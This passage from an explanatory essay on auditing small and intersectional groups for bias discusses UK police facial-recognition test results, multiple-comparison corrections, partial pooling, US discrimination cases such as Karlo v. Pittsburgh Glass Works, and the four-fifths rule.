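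NPL's criterion about practical consequences better supports its conclusion, at least for short watchlists. With a list of 1,000, typical of South Wales Police, the estimated false match rate was below 1 in 30,000 for every intersectional group, even at a threshold of 0.56. With a list of 10,000 and the default threshold, the overall rate was about 1 in 6,000, or roughly six false alerts among the 38,000 people who passed the cameras on the busiest day of the trial.

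Readers drew opposite conclusions from these results. The trade publication ID Tech Wire wrote that "bias was eliminated from the system", which does not follow from a non-significant result. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the study confirmed significant race and sex biases that settings could only mitigate. The false matches support this for race but not for sex, since men and women had almost equal numbers of them at a threshold of 0.56. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, Mansfield told MPs that bias against Black people appeared at low thresholds, which he believed the police did not use.

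### The national database's search tool

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that every UK force uses to search the Police National Database. NPL reused the photos of 401 people from 2022 and ran 3,914 searches for people whose own picture was not among about 180,000 custody photos. Any match was therefore false. Thresholds for Cognitec and NeoFace are on different scales, so readers can't compare them directly. The false match rates were:

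| | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 0.4% | 3.8% | 41.7% |
| **Men** | 0.1% | 1.5% | 23.2% |
| **Asian** | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| **Black** | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| **White** | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| **Asian women** | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| **Asian men** | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| **Black women** | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| **Black men** | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
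| **White women** | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| **White men** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

An audit at 0.8 that looked at sex and race only separately would have misdescribed the problem. It would have found more false matches for women than for men, and for Black people than for White people. But the gap by sex came entirely from Black women. Black men had very few false matches, and among the other subjects, women had a rate of about 1.2% and men about 1.8%.

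In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey report that false matches were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for White women at certain settings. This ratio, 9.9% to 0.1%, is unreliable because 0.1% of roughly 800 searches is about one false match, and one more would have halved the ratio. The difference of nearly ten percentage points is much more reliable.

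### A gap that survives correction

NPL states that corrections for multiple tests "were not needed". It ran 12 main tests, six on false matches and six on correct ones, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12 = 0.0042. The differences by sex (p = 0.025) and age (p = 0.005) are not significant at that threshold, though age narrowly misses it. The differences by race and between Black women and Black men remain significant (both p < 0.001).

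The gap between Black women and Black men is even clearer at 0.7. NPL searched with about ten photos of each person, and photos of the same person tend to give the same result. The most cautious approach is to count each person as a single trial, which gives 60 Black women and 51 Black men. The standard error of the gap is then

√( 0.716 × 0.284/60 + 0.268 × 0.732/51 ) ≈ 0.085

The gap of 44.8 percentage points is 5.3 times its standard error and has a p-value below one in a million. It would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 comparisons. A disparity this large can be detected even in a group as small as 60.

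Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false matches but created a gap between racial groups in correct matches. The software then found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. The false matches matter more for civil liberties, because they can make an innocent person a suspect.

A false match puts the person in the database at risk, not the unknown person in the CCTV image. Most false matches have the same race and sex as the person in the image, so a high false match rate for images of Black women mostly puts other Black women under suspicion. NPL estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.7 if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women make up 1% of the arrests it used but would be 9% of the top false matches, while White men make up 69% of arrests and would be 29%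 of the top false matches. The real shares would differ because NPL's test database held equal numbers from each group.

### How the police and the Home Office responded

According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the order a month after issuing it. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender biases.

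Neither side can tell from those percentages how many of the lost leads were correct. With NPL's clear photos, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 cuts false matches from 33% to 0.2%, while correct matches fall only from 99.8% to 97.4%. With blurred CCTV images, the higher threshold would probably lose more correct matches.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that, at the operational setting, the system finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. NPL measured a rate that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the disparities are large.

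The public learned of the results in December 2025. Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard only the week before it commented. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

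The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match. The police reissued their training and guidance on these checks. The Home Office also asked for an inspection and bought a replacement algorithm. It says the new algorithm has settings with no significant demographic variation. That claim needs the same scrutiny as the 2023 one, because in a test with 60 Black women, zero false matches would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 5%.

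The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches. The human check is therefore weaker than the Home Office had suggested, although forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Earlier in November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

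### How small is too small

NPL reports a false match rate of 0.0% for White men at 0.8, with a standard error of 0.0%, because none of the 86 had a false match. The usual formula for a standard error fails when a small group has no errors or only errors, so a standard error of zero here doesn't mean the rate is certain.

Ferrara and colleagues avoid this by using two tests. Both compare the share of a group that gets a favourable decision with the share among everyone else. If at least 30 people inside the group and 30 outside it got each decision, they use an ordinary large-sample test, called a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian test:

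1. Start by treating every possible combination of rates as equally plausible.
2. Update this with the number of favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group.
3. Draw many pairs of rates that fit the updated picture, and calculate the gap for each pair.
4. Report a disparity if the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero.

If we apply the same reasoning to the 86 White men, the share who would have a false match could be as high as about 4%.

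The Bayesian test also explains the limit of 35 people mentioned earlier. Suppose a system refuses 90% of people overall and all n members of a small group. The probability that the group's true refusal rate is below 90% is then 0.9^(n+1). The test uses the middle 95% of the distribution, which leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it finds a disparity only if this probability is below 0.025. The probability is 0.02503 with 34 members, which is just too high, and 0.0225 with 35.

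That limit applies to a single comparison. If an auditor tests 100 groups with a Bonferroni correction, the probability has to fall below 0.00025, and even a group whose members were all refused needs at least 78 members to meet that threshold.

When the harm is rare, as with false matches, the problem is instead that a test of a small group will usually miss even a large disparity. Suppose 2% of people overall have a false match. Two cases in a group of ten would be enough for a significant result, but a group of that size with three times the overall risk would have two or more cases only 12% of the time.

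In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used artificial medical data with disparities they had built in. The number of diseases for which a patient attribute gave a significant result correlated at only 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the audit could have detected. Auditors should publish that smallest detectable gap beside every result that shows no disparity, so readers can tell whether a group did well or was too small to test.

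### What small groups are owed

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that small groups present a moral problem as well as a statistical one. They propose three requirements for a fairness measure. It should set the same standard for every group, apply one idea of fairness consistently, and not reward a developer for knowing less or making predictions worse.

They object to weighting each disparity by a group's share of the data, as Kearns and colleagues do, because it gives small groups weak protection and a developer could pass an audit by keeping a group small. Suppose a model is right about 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 5%, the gap becomes 0.035, though the model is no worse.

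They suggest asking instead whether the model performs well enough for every group, and describe two ways to test this. An "optimist" assumes that it does until the data prove otherwise, while a "pessimist" assumes that it doesn't. For a group of n people with accuracy m, the optimist accepts any standard up to the higher of these two limits, and the pessimist accepts only standards below the lower one:

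m ± 1.64 × √( m(1 − m)/n )

In NPL's live test, the recognition rate for Black women was 83%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. The optimist would accept a required rate of up to 88.5%, which is 11 points above the pessimist's limit of 77.5%. NPL's significance criterion is a version of the optimist's test, while the certificates of Cherian and Candès follow the pessimist's approach.

Himmelreich and colleagues concede that the optimist's test can reward a developer for not collecting data. In experiments on 18 datasets, however, both measures tended to improve as they added data. This is only partly reassuring, because they also trained the models on the added data, which made the models more accurate. A vendor with a finished model still has a reason to avoid testing it on small groups. The formula is also unreliable for tiny groups. In their results, it gave a group with one member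 a lower limit for accuracy of −0.11, which is impossible.

They also admit that they do not address multiple testing in depth and in effect assume that nobody belongs to more than one group. Multiple testing matters a great deal for the optimist because, even if a model exactly met the standard for all 2,592 groups in their European example, about 130 would fail by chance. A Bonferroni correction would fix this, even for overlapping groups, but would leave the optimist with very little statistical power.

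A pessimistic auditor, who requires a model to pass a test for every group, doesn't need to correct for the number of groups. If the model falls short for even one group, it can pass the audit only if the test for that group makes an error, and the chance of that stays at about 5% however many groups there are. But adding groups makes a fair model more likely to fail. With ten independent tests, each with a 90% chance of a pass, a model that meets the standard for all ten groups passes the audit only 35% of the time.

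### Borrowing information from other groups

Another approach is partial pooling, which estimates all the groups together, as Kline and colleagues did with the companies in their experiment. Each group's estimate is a mixture of its own rate and the average rate:

pooled rate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the true rates vary between groups, and s is the standard error of the group's observed rate. A large group has a small s, so its estimate stays very close to its observed rate, while a small group's estimate moves most of the way to the average.

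Partial pooling reduces the typical error in estimates of group rates. Suppose a hiring tool selects about half of all applicants, and true selection rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points between groups. For a group of 25 people, the typical error is ten points for the observed rate and about 4.5 for the partially pooled rate. Auditors who use pooling will also raise fewer false alarms, though pooling doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false findings.

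Pooling may hide a real harm. If one of those groups has a true rate 20 points below the average, its pooled estimate will typically be only four points below.

In NPL's results at 0.8, the six intersectional rates average 3.1%, and subtracting the sampling variance, as Lum and colleagues recommend, gives a τ of about 3.6 points. For Black women, s is 2.6 points and w is 0.66, so pooling lowers their rate from 9.9% to 7.6%, which is still an obvious disparity. If NPL had tested only six Black women and found the same 9.9%, s would have been about 8 points and the pooled rate 4.2%, close to the rate for Asian people.

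Structured regression refines this by pooling each group's estimate towards a prediction for that group instead of one average. The simplest version adds an effect for sex to an effect for race. Analysts usually work with log-odds, which keep the predicted rates between 0 and 1. Adding the two effects in NPL's data without converting to log-odds predicts a false match rate of 6.4% for Black women and 3.9% for Black men. The gap shrinks from 9.5 percentage points to 2.4 because the model applies the same sex difference to every racial group.

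An analyst can allow for exceptions by giving each intersection its own term, but pooling pulls those terms towards zero, most strongly in small groups. In the extreme case of the classifier that approved only Black men and white women, sex and race have no effect on their own, so a model without intersectional terms would estimate a 50% approval rate for all four groups.

Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models may give more accurate estimates, but argue that these don't allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. Bayesian estimates do come with their own intervals, however. The more serious concern is that when a model pools data across groups, a small group's estimate depends mostly on what happened to people outside it. An auditor who pools should therefore publish each group's own rate and interval beside the pooled estimate, and collect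 more data on any group for which the two differ widely.

Auditors who can choose whom to test can avoid much of this problem by recruiting more people from small groups. NPL recruited 60 Black women. Black people make up about 4% of the population of England and Wales, so a proportional sample of 401 would have included about eight Black women. A false match rate of 9.9% would then have had a standard error of about seven points, and NPL could not have distinguished it from zero.

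## Subgroup claims in US courts

NPL recruited extra Black women so that its test could detect a disparity among them. A worker who sues an employer can't do that, because the evidence consists of the people the employer hired, promoted or laid off. US judges have disagreed about which groups a worker may compare. Several worried that if courts accepted one subgroup, they would have to accept them all, and somebody could then always find a disparity to sue over.

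Most of these cases rest on two statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over. Under either one, a worker can challenge a neutral practice because of its adverse impact. The worker must first make a prima facie case by showing a significant disparity and identifying the practice that caused it. The employer then has to justify the practice. Under the ADEA, the employer wins if it shows that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Under Title VII, the employer must show business necessity, and the worker can still win by proving that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

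### Black women as a group

In the 1970s General Motors laid off workers in St. Louis by seniority, most recent hires first. Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women sued, arguing that this rule prolonged the company's past discrimination against Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, Judge Wangelin (1976) ruled that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". He feared that allowing combined claims would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

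He then considered each attribute separately. He rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had hired women for years before 1964, and told the plaintiffs to pursue the race claim through another lawsuit against the company. Crenshaw's 1989 article *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* pointed out that General Motors had hired only White women before 1964. All the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in the layoffs. Looking at women as a whole hid this, as it would for the classifier that approves only Black men and White women.

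Wangelin had also objected that a combined claim would be a "super-remedy", giving Black women more protection than Black men. Crenshaw replied that his approach gave Black women less protection, because it covered them only when their experience matched that of White women or Black men.

Wangelin was right that the number of possible groups grows quickly, but these plaintiffs had named only one, their own. The risk of a false finding in that comparison does not depend on how many others someone else could make.

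Each federal appeals court covers a region called a circuit, and one circuit's rulings do not bind the others. In 1977, the Eighth Circuit affirmed part of Wangelin's decision in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. It relied on a new Supreme Court ruling that protected genuine seniority systems, not on Wangelin's reasoning about combined claims, which it did not fully accept.

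Three years later the Fifth Circuit accepted a combined claim. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, said that a community organisation in Texas had refused to promote her because of her race and sex. A Black man had got one of the jobs she wanted, which weakened any claim based on race alone. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, Judge Randall (1980) held that the trial court should have considered the two attributes together. The court refused to accept a result that "leaves black women without a viable Title VII remedy", as quoted in *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination*.

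### A limit of two attributes

In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted combined claims but worried that they would turn discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra". It therefore allowed a claim to combine at most two protected attributes.

Limiting groups to one or two attributes greatly reduces how many are possible. With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2n groups defined by one attribute and 2n(n − 1) defined by two, for a total of 2n². Five attributes give 50 groups instead of 242, and ten give 200 instead of 59,048.

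But the limit does little to control false findings. Someone who tested all 50 groups would still have a 92% chance of at least one false finding if the comparisons were independent. A plaintiff who named a three-attribute group before seeing any figures would have only the usual 5% chance of a false finding, yet the court's rule would exclude that claim.

More recently, the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to accept a claim combining sex and age under Title VII, in *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), a case about older women whom a Colorado casino had laid off. The court described a comparison between older women and older men, so an employer that treats the women worse can be liable for sex discrimination even if women as a whole do well.

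Winning such a case is still difficult. In a law-review study of federal cases, Kotkin found that employers won 96% of their requests for judgment without a trial when workers alleged several kinds of discrimination, compared with 73% in discrimination cases generally. Some of this difference may be because workers with weak evidence add more claims.

Small subgroups also make a disparity harder to prove. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), which Crenshaw discusses, the Ninth Circuit would not let a Black woman represent all women at the company, so she had to prove her case with statistics on Black women alone. Suppose an employer promotes 20% of 200 White men and 10% of 100 women, including 2 of 20 Black women. The 10-point gap between the men and all the women has a z-score of 2.2, but the same gap between the men and the Black women has a z-score of only 1.1. A court that recognises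 combined claims should therefore let the plaintiff also use the broader figures where they support her case.

### The Pittsburgh layoffs

Age claims show the problem of subgroups more clearly, because anybody can define a new group by moving the age cut-off. On 31 March 2009, Pittsburgh Glass Works laid off about 100 salaried employees across more than 40 locations or divisions. Unit managers chose whom to dismiss. The company gave them no training or written guidelines and did not check the results for adverse impact. Rudolph Karlo and several colleagues, all over 50, sued under the ADEA.

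Their expert, the management professor Michael Campion, compared layoff rates above and below four ages. Judge McVerry (2015), in *Karlo et al v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC*, reports the results of Campion's main analysis, which covered 876 employees:

| Older group | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **40 and over** | 1.51 | 0.13 |
| **45, 50 and 55 and over** | 2.15 to 2.46 | 0.032 to 0.014 |

Employees aged 50 or over were 59% more likely to lose their jobs than younger ones, according to the EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae*, which supported the workers. The published ratios and z-scores imply that roughly 200 employees were under 40 and that 8% or 9% of them lost their jobs, compared with about 10% of employees in their forties and about 15% of those aged 50 or over.

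The result depended on the cut-off because moving employees in their forties into the older group narrows the gap from about 5.6 percentage points to 3.8 and leaves only about 200 younger people for comparison, which makes the estimate noisier.

### The missing correction

McVerry barred Campion's statistics from the trial. He objected to errors in the data and to the lack of a Bonferroni correction, and called the search through age groups "data-snooping, plain and simple".

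The employer's expert, the statistician James Rosenberger, had counted five age groups, so the p-value had to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01. Campion replied that he had tested only four. He had left out employees aged 60 or over because just 14 of them had lost their jobs, too few to detect much. With four tests the threshold is 0.0125, and Campion's smallest p-value, 0.014, is above both thresholds.

The number of tests would have mattered under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With four tests, the threshold for the third smallest p-value is 0.0375, so all three significant results remain significant. With five tests, the threshold falls to 0.03, and the result with a p-value of 0.032 is no longer significant.

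Five independent tests of a fair layoff have a 23% chance of producing at least one false finding. The chance is lower here because the age groups are nested: everybody over 55 is also over 50 and 45. If 75%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 8% of employees were above the five cut-offs, the chance would be about 18%. The Bonferroni correction is somewhat too strict in this case, but testing without a correction would still produce false findings far more than 5% of the time.

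Campion argued that he had tested a few logical cut-offs to see whether the risk of dismissal rose with age, rather than testing every possible one. He also compared the run of significant results to replication in different samples, but that comparison is weak because the samples overlap. If luck alone had produced a z of 2.46 at age 50, the z at 45 or 55 would average about 1.5 or 1.6.

The workers had a better argument. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC*, they sued on behalf of employees aged 50 or over in September 2010, more than a year before Campion's first analysis in December 2011. If they chose the cut-off without looking at the pattern of layoffs, they needed only the test at 50, which was significant without a correction. However, the company had given departing employees a list of job titles and birth dates with their severance papers,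 so the workers or their lawyers could have seen the pattern before choosing.

A single test for a trend with age would have avoided the dispute over cut-offs. Such a test gives a z of about 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.02 when applied to the approximate rates above, with three age bands. Campion submitted a supplementary analysis that he said controlled the error rate by using only one test.

Campion had also run five other analyses, which added earlier layoffs, retirements or both. If all six analyses used the same four cut-offs, he made 24 comparisons, and the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.002. McVerry rejected the five additional analyses as speculation because nobody had shown that the people who retired were really victims of the layoffs. Readers can reasonably treat these five as checks on the main result only if Campion chose the main analysis before seeing the others.

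### The appeal

The Third Circuit ruled for the workers on both the correction and the age groups. On the correction, Chief Judge Smith (2017), in *Rudolph Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC*, held that McVerry had applied too strict a standard to expert evidence. An expert needs good grounds for a conclusion but does not have to be right. The lack of a correction may make the evidence less persuasive, but it does not make it inadmissible, and the employer can challenge the evidence before the jury.

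Smith left open whether corrections are sometimes necessary. He said an error can be serious enough to exclude the evidence, and he cited a Texas case in which a judge applied the Holm–Bonferroni method because an expert had made so many comparisons. That method tests the smallest p-value against α/K, the next against α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. It would not have helped Campion, whose smallest p-value fails at the first step.

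On the age groups, Smith relied mainly on the wording of the ADEA, which bans discrimination because of an "individual's age". The Supreme Court had already held that replacing a 56-year-old with a 40-year-old could be age discrimination, even though the law protects both. Smith reasoned that favouring workers in their forties can't excuse a layoff rule that harms workers in their fifties.

He also cited *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which Black employees failed a written test more often than White ones. The state replied that it had promoted a larger share of Black candidates overall. The Supreme Court rejected this "bottom-line" defence because Title VII protects individuals, and good results for some members of a group do not compensate others. The same reasoning counts against relying on pooled results that hide disparities at individual employers or in individual jobs.

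### Gerrymandered age groups

The company warned that workers would "gerrymander" age groups until they found a significant result. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a similar argument in its brief. The Chamber described the claim in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* as a "transparent attempt to manipulate the size" of the protected group.

Three other circuits had already rejected claims based on age subgroups. In *Lowe v. Commack* (1989), the Second Circuit objected that any plaintiff could use his or her own age as the cut-off. The Sixth Circuit followed it in 1991. In 1999 the Eighth Circuit added that allowing such claims would require employers planning layoffs to achieve parity among a "virtually infinite number of age subgroups", and that they might have to consider age to do so.

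Smith answered that the danger of bad statistics is a reason to examine the statistics, not to forbid the claim. A court can ask whether the result holds at several age cut-offs and whether the expert chose them for a reason that did not depend on the data. He also approved a limit, accepted by the workers and the EEOC, that a subgroup may have a minimum age but no maximum, because the ADEA protects older workers from bias in favor of younger ones. A 52-year-old worker, for example, can't bring a claim for employees aged 50 to 55 while ignoring favorable results for those over 55.

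This limit leaves little room for gerrymandering. If an analyst can start a group at any age from 40 to 70, there are 31 possible groups with no maximum age, but 496 if the analyst can also choose the age at which the group ends. The 31 groups also overlap so heavily that they provide far fewer than 31 independent chances of a false finding.

Smith's reply to the Eighth Circuit is less complete. Quoting earlier cases, he acknowledged that a neutral practice "will inevitably have some disproportionate impact on one group or another". He reasoned that employers need not achieve parity, because a worker must show a significant disparity and identify the practice behind it, and the employer can still defend the practice as reasonable. The last two safeguards do not depend on the number of comparisons. But a significant disparity is much weaker evidence when an expert searches many groups without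 correcting for the number of comparisons, so the trial judge has to know how many groups the expert examined.

No court decided whether Campion's evidence was good enough. After the appeal the remaining parties settled on undisclosed terms, and the court dismissed the case on 8 May 2017, according to Clearinghouse. One plaintiff had separately won $922,060 from a jury for retaliation, a claim that did not depend on the statistics.

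### Whether to correct at all

Experts in court can disagree about corrections partly because scientists do. Paetzold and Willborn, in the handbook that Smith cites, call Bonferroni "good statistical practice" but add that behavioural and social scientists have not used it widely or consistently.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against any correction in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). Corrections assume that chance explains everything in the data, which he considered a poor starting point for studying a world with real causes. Reducing false findings also means missing more real ones. He argued that researchers should follow up leads that may turn out to be wrong, and should not penalise themselves for having looked at more of them.

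Rothman's argument has some force in discrimination cases. If an expert must correct for every comparison, an employer could weaken evidence of age discrimination by asking for tests of other attributes, just as a vendor could pad an audit with extra comparisons.

The argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is that a reader who sees only the most extreme of 50 results can't judge it by a threshold meant for one. Rothman's approach therefore works only if the analyst reports all the comparisons and readers treat the extreme ones as leads to investigate. Litigation makes this difficult because each side has a reason to present only the results that help it.

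The epidemiologist Sander Greenland takes a position between these two in *Analysis Goals, Error-Cost Sensitivity, and Analysis Hacking* (2021). He argues that whether to correct depends on the purpose of the analysis and the cost of each kind of error, so people with different interests will reasonably disagree. He generally prefers estimating related effects jointly to applying a standard correction.

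The earlier example of 100 comparisons with ten real disparities shows how much the costs matter. Suppose a missed disparity costs one unit and a false finding costs F units. The average total cost is then:

| Approach | Missed disparities | False findings | Total cost if F = 1 | Total cost if F = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 92 |
| **Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%** | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 10 |
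| **Bonferroni** | 7.5 | 0.05 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

Leaving the tests uncorrected works best when a false finding is less than about 0.9 times as harmful as a missed disparity. Bonferroni works best when a false finding is more than about ten times as harmful, and Benjamini–Hochberg works best in between. These thresholds depend on the assumed number of real disparities and the power to detect them. Retesting on fresh data would work better than any of these, but an employer can't repeat a layoff to provide it.

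US civil courts usually decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, so they treat mistakes against either side as about equally serious. With the two kinds of mistake weighted equally in this example, no correction and Benjamini–Hochberg perform almost equally well, and Bonferroni does worse. A false finding at the prima facie stage is also less serious than a false verdict, because the employer can still justify the practice, though it has to pay for the litigation.

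The dispute over corrections mostly disappears when a plaintiff names one group in advance. Rothman would make no correction, and a supporter of corrections would have only one comparison, which needs none. Greenland's approach still requires deciding whether 0.05 is the right threshold given the consequences of error. The plaintiff should be able to show when and why she chose the group, since she could have chosen it after looking at the data.

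Some selection remains even then, because lawyers choose which layoffs to challenge. If 100 fair employers each lay off staff, two or three will show a statistically significant gap against workers over 50 by chance, and those employers are the most likely to be sued. A correction within one case can't account for this, so courts also need evidence about how the employer made its decisions.

On Rothman's approach, an auditor who searches every group can publish all the uncorrected results as leads for investigation. If the auditor instead announces that the system discriminates against the groups with the worst results, the auditor needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Greenland's approach would allow a lenient threshold for identifying leads and a stricter one for claiming discrimination.

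### Two or three standard deviations

US courts often express significance as a number of standard deviations, which means the z-score. The phrase comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years the county had summoned 870 people, of whom 339 were Mexican American. A random process would have produced about 688 on average, with a standard deviation of

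√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall was therefore about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that for large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It applied the same idea to teacher hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* later that year.

The choice between two and three standard deviations made no difference when the gap was 29, but it matters in closer cases. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of 0.046, and three to 0.0027. Campion's significant results all fell between these thresholds. A threshold of three would satisfy a Bonferroni correction for up to 18 comparisons. A judge could therefore reasonably require about two standard deviations when a plaintiff named the group in advance, and closer to three when an expert searched many groups.

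Courts and experts also misread what these thresholds mean. In the report that McVerry summarises, Campion wrote that a difference beyond about two standard deviations has a "95% probability" of not being due to chance. But a p-value does not give the probability that the process was fair. In the example of 100 uncorrected comparisons, 36% of the significant results were false, so a significant result had a 64% probability of being real, not 95%.

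### Significant but small

A disparity can pass the two-standard-deviation test and still be small. The Supreme Court has described the required disparity as "significant", "substantial" and "gross" in different cases without setting a minimum size, and appeals courts disagree about whether statistical significance is enough.

The First Circuit held in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that police officers had made a prima facie case by showing a statistically significant disparity, without also having to show that it was large. Boston's police force tested officers' hair for drugs, and more than 99% of White officers passed, compared with more than 98% of Black officers. The impact ratio was therefore about 0.99, but the gap was statistically significant.

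The Second Circuit had taken a stricter view in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991). On a written promotion exam, 50 of 64 Black candidates and 455 of 508 White candidates passed, for an impact ratio of 0.87 and a z of 2.68. The court did not consider this disparity substantial enough, noting that it would have lost statistical significance if two more Black candidates had passed. With 52 passes, z falls to 1.98, just below two.

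Counting how many outcomes would have to change is a useful check on results from small groups. But the Boston sample was large, so it gave a precise estimate of a small gap. The Second Circuit's objection about two candidates doesn't apply there. In such a case, a court has to decide whether a small but certain harm is enough to make an employer justify its practice.

The Third Circuit had set no uniform rule when it decided Karlo's case. It had declined to require the four-fifths rule in a 2010 decision that McVerry quotes. The Pittsburgh layoffs show one difficulty with requiring it: the result can depend on whether layoff rates or retention rates are compared. Employees under 50 lost their jobs at 0.63 times the rate of older employees, which fails the rule. But about 85% of the older employees kept their jobs, compared with about 90% of the younger ones, a ratio of 0.94, which passes.

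The disagreement between circuits matters more as employers use software to assess large numbers of applicants. The pooled gap between Black and White applicants at pymetrics had a z of about 41 and an impact ratio of 0.90. If a single US employer had those results, its applicants could probably make a prima facie case in Boston but might not be able to in New York.

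## Written thresholds: the US selection guidelines and Colorado's insurance tests

With a written threshold, employers and insurers know beforehand how large a gap will attract scrutiny, whereas judges choose a threshold after somebody has sued. The best-known American example is the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

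### The rule and its exceptions

Under the guidelines, an employer checks each job once a year. It compares men with women, and each of five racial or ethnic groups with the one that has the highest selection rate, so at most five ratios per job can fall below 0.8. The employer checks the separate stages of the selection process only if the process as a whole fails. This limits the number of comparisons, because checking every stage of a five-stage process would produce 25 ratios. But an employer with 20 kinds of job still makes 100 comparisons a year.

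The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* illustrates exceptions to the 0.8 threshold in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. Suppose national figures show that a ban on applicants with arrest records would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The selection rates would be 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still treat the ban as having an adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded.

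A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, Black applicants would have had the higher hiring rate. The agencies consider it inappropriate to act when hiring one different person would reverse the result.

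This check is easy to apply, but it screens out only the smallest samples. With ten times as many people in every category, the ratio is still 0.75, and nine hires would have to change to reverse the disparity. Yet the p-value is about 0.11, so chance remains a plausible explanation. The agency must judge whether 1,000 applicants still count as "small numbers".

### How often the rule errs

The agencies chose not to rely mainly on significance tests because, as they correctly noted, a test on a small sample will often fail to confirm even a large real difference. Suppose a tool selects 10% of White applicants and 5% of Black applicants in the long run, and 150 White and 50 Black people apply. A significance test would detect the disparity about 15% of the time, while the four-fifths rule would flag it 79% of the time.

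The price is a large number of false alarms. Roth, Bobko and Switzer simulated hiring decisions for *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (2006). They found that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups did not really differ, and that requiring statistical significance as well reduced these errors. A simple calculation shows how large the problem can be. For a procedure that treats everyone alike, the chance that one particular group's ratio falls below 0.8 is roughly:

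| Share of applicants selected | 50 in the group, 150 in the comparison group | 200 in the group, 600 in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 20% |
| 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5% |

If an employer fairly filled 20 jobs of the kind in the top left cell, about seven of them would be flagged for that one group.

The agencies described the rule as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, and said it was not a legal definition. For that purpose, a rule that catches 79% of severe disparities and raises a false alarm a third of the time may be worth having.

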